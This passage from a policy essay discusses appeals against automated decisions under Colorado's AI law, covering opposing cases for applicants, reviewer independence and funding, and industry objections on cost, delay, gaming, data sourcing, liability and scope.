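The person should receive the first three items with the refusal, because she can't request information she doesn't know exists. When an agency plans to end a benefit, she should get these items early enough to reply before the payments stop. The full arguments can wait until she asks. This keeps the first letter short and gives people whose refusals are plainly sound less encouragement to appeal.

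It is unclear whether the reviewer may also receive the case directly in Colorado. Staney quotes the adopted rules as providing that AI "may not assist" in a human review. This is presumably meant to stop a system from steering the person who checks it, but giving the reviewer arguments for reversal would seem to be assistance too. The statute exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, and an opposing case does more than that. It would probably be safer to send the case to the applicant, who can then submit the points she agrees with as her own. Regulators could also allow AI material that argues solely for the person who appealed, since it can hardly help the institution defend its decision.

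The August draft calls for a reviewer who did not make the original decision and, where feasible, is not a subordinate of the person who did. It would also protect reviewers from retaliation and from pressure by senior managers. These are sensible minimum conditions, but the reviewer still works for the institution. For decisions with severe consequences, such as those about benefits, people should be able to appeal a second time to an outside body, which would receive the dated opposing case.

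An institution that automates its decisions should pay for appeals against them, because it chose to automate and keeps the savings. Even a small fee would discourage the people who most need a benefit or loan from appealing. Small lenders might share a review service, as they already buy credit scores from outside companies. Independent advisers are harder to fund, since an adviser paid directly by the bank has a conflict of interest. Paying them from a levy on all institutions covered by the rule would avoid this.

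### Operators' objections

Businesses raised several of these issues during Colorado's rulemaking. The duties they objected to were more modest, but most of their objections would apply more strongly to opposing cases.

One objection concerns cost and preparation time. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026) warned that lenders might have as little as two months between settled rules and the start date. In that time they would have to find and train reviewers, give them access to primary evidence, and set up records. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that the state has published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs, and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules. These are good reasons for a later or staged start, but they don't show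 that the duty costs more than it is worth, and neither side can settle that without figures.

The extra staff time depends heavily on the kind of decision. Suppose a bank refuses 20,000 people a year, and opposing cases raise the share who ask for a review from 2% to 8%. The 1,200 extra reviews, at 45 minutes each, would take 900 hours, about half of one full-time job. An agency with the same numbers that spent five hours on each disability file would need 6,000 hours, or three to four extra staff. Requests that only correct a record would take less time, since software can produce the new estimate. These figures are invented, and a pilot could replace them with real ones.

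More appeals also cause delay. USFN's *Colorado Recalibrates AI Compliance Rules* warns mortgage servicers that disputes will require human intervention and can slow their processes. The law intends some of that delay, because correcting a wrong decision matters more than finishing quickly. But a large number of hopeless appeals would also delay the good ones. Sending full arguments only on request should help, and so would a separate fast queue for appeals that meet a reversal criterion.

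The objection about gaming is stronger. Crenshaw argues that disclosed scores could help people reverse-engineer a model's logic and commit fraud. The Chamber therefore wants companies to disclose the categories of data behind a score but not the score itself. Our applicant would then not learn that she had missed the threshold by only 0.08. US lenders must already tell refused applicants any credit bureau score they used, so disclosing a score alone would hardly be radical. Someone who collected and compared thousands of opposing cases would learn much more about the model's logic. A bank could limit this by using broad bands to report how close an applicant came to the threshold.

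Some parts of an opposing case are also easier to abuse than others. Telling people that a certain job title raises the estimate invites them to exaggerate. Our applicant can't exploit being told that the default will no longer count if it belongs to someone else, because she has to prove that it does. She could forge rent statements, but a reviewer can check them with her bank. Any rule that lets institutions withhold material on grounds of fraud should require them to show it to the regulator, as the Dun & Bradstreet judgment does for trade secrets.

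Crenshaw also objects to the October draft's requirement that companies name every source of personal data, including their suppliers' sources. A company with many suppliers may be unable to trace them all. The Chamber would prefer to name categories such as "consumer reporting agencies", but a category wouldn't tell an applicant whom to contact. The Chamber's fallback proposal, naming only the company that supplied the data directly, is more reasonable. Our applicant could ask that company to correct the default or tell her where it came from. Federal law already requires lenders to name the credit bureau when its report contributed to a refusal.

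Institutions may worry most about liability, because an opposing case puts the best arguments against them in writing. A rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination could quote the employer's own system in court. Colorado's law has a 60-day correction period and creates no new right to sue, which limits the risk under that law but not under others. The August draft notes several times that a proper review does not protect a company from liability under other laws.

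Some legal protection seems justified, because a company that fears the opposing case will be used against it will make that case as weak as it can. Lawmakers could specify that an opposing case is not an admission that the decision was wrong, while still allowing every underlying fact as evidence. US evidence law treats safety repairs in a similar way. Someone injured on a staircase generally can't use a later repair to prove that the owner was negligent, but can still prove that the stairs were broken. The protection should not cover a company that found a fault in its decision and left it out of the opposing case.

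Industry groups also want the rules to cover fewer systems. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) argues that Colorado's broad wording could discourage innovation and leave companies with different duties in different states. It prefers California's narrower test, which covers only systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A common standard would save money, but that test would leave out many people whose cases an official approves after glancing at a score. Staney reports that Colorado's adopted rules presume a score influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw it, though the institution can rebut this with evidence of an independent review. That evidence should be easy to produce if the official did examine the file separately and someone recorded it at the time.
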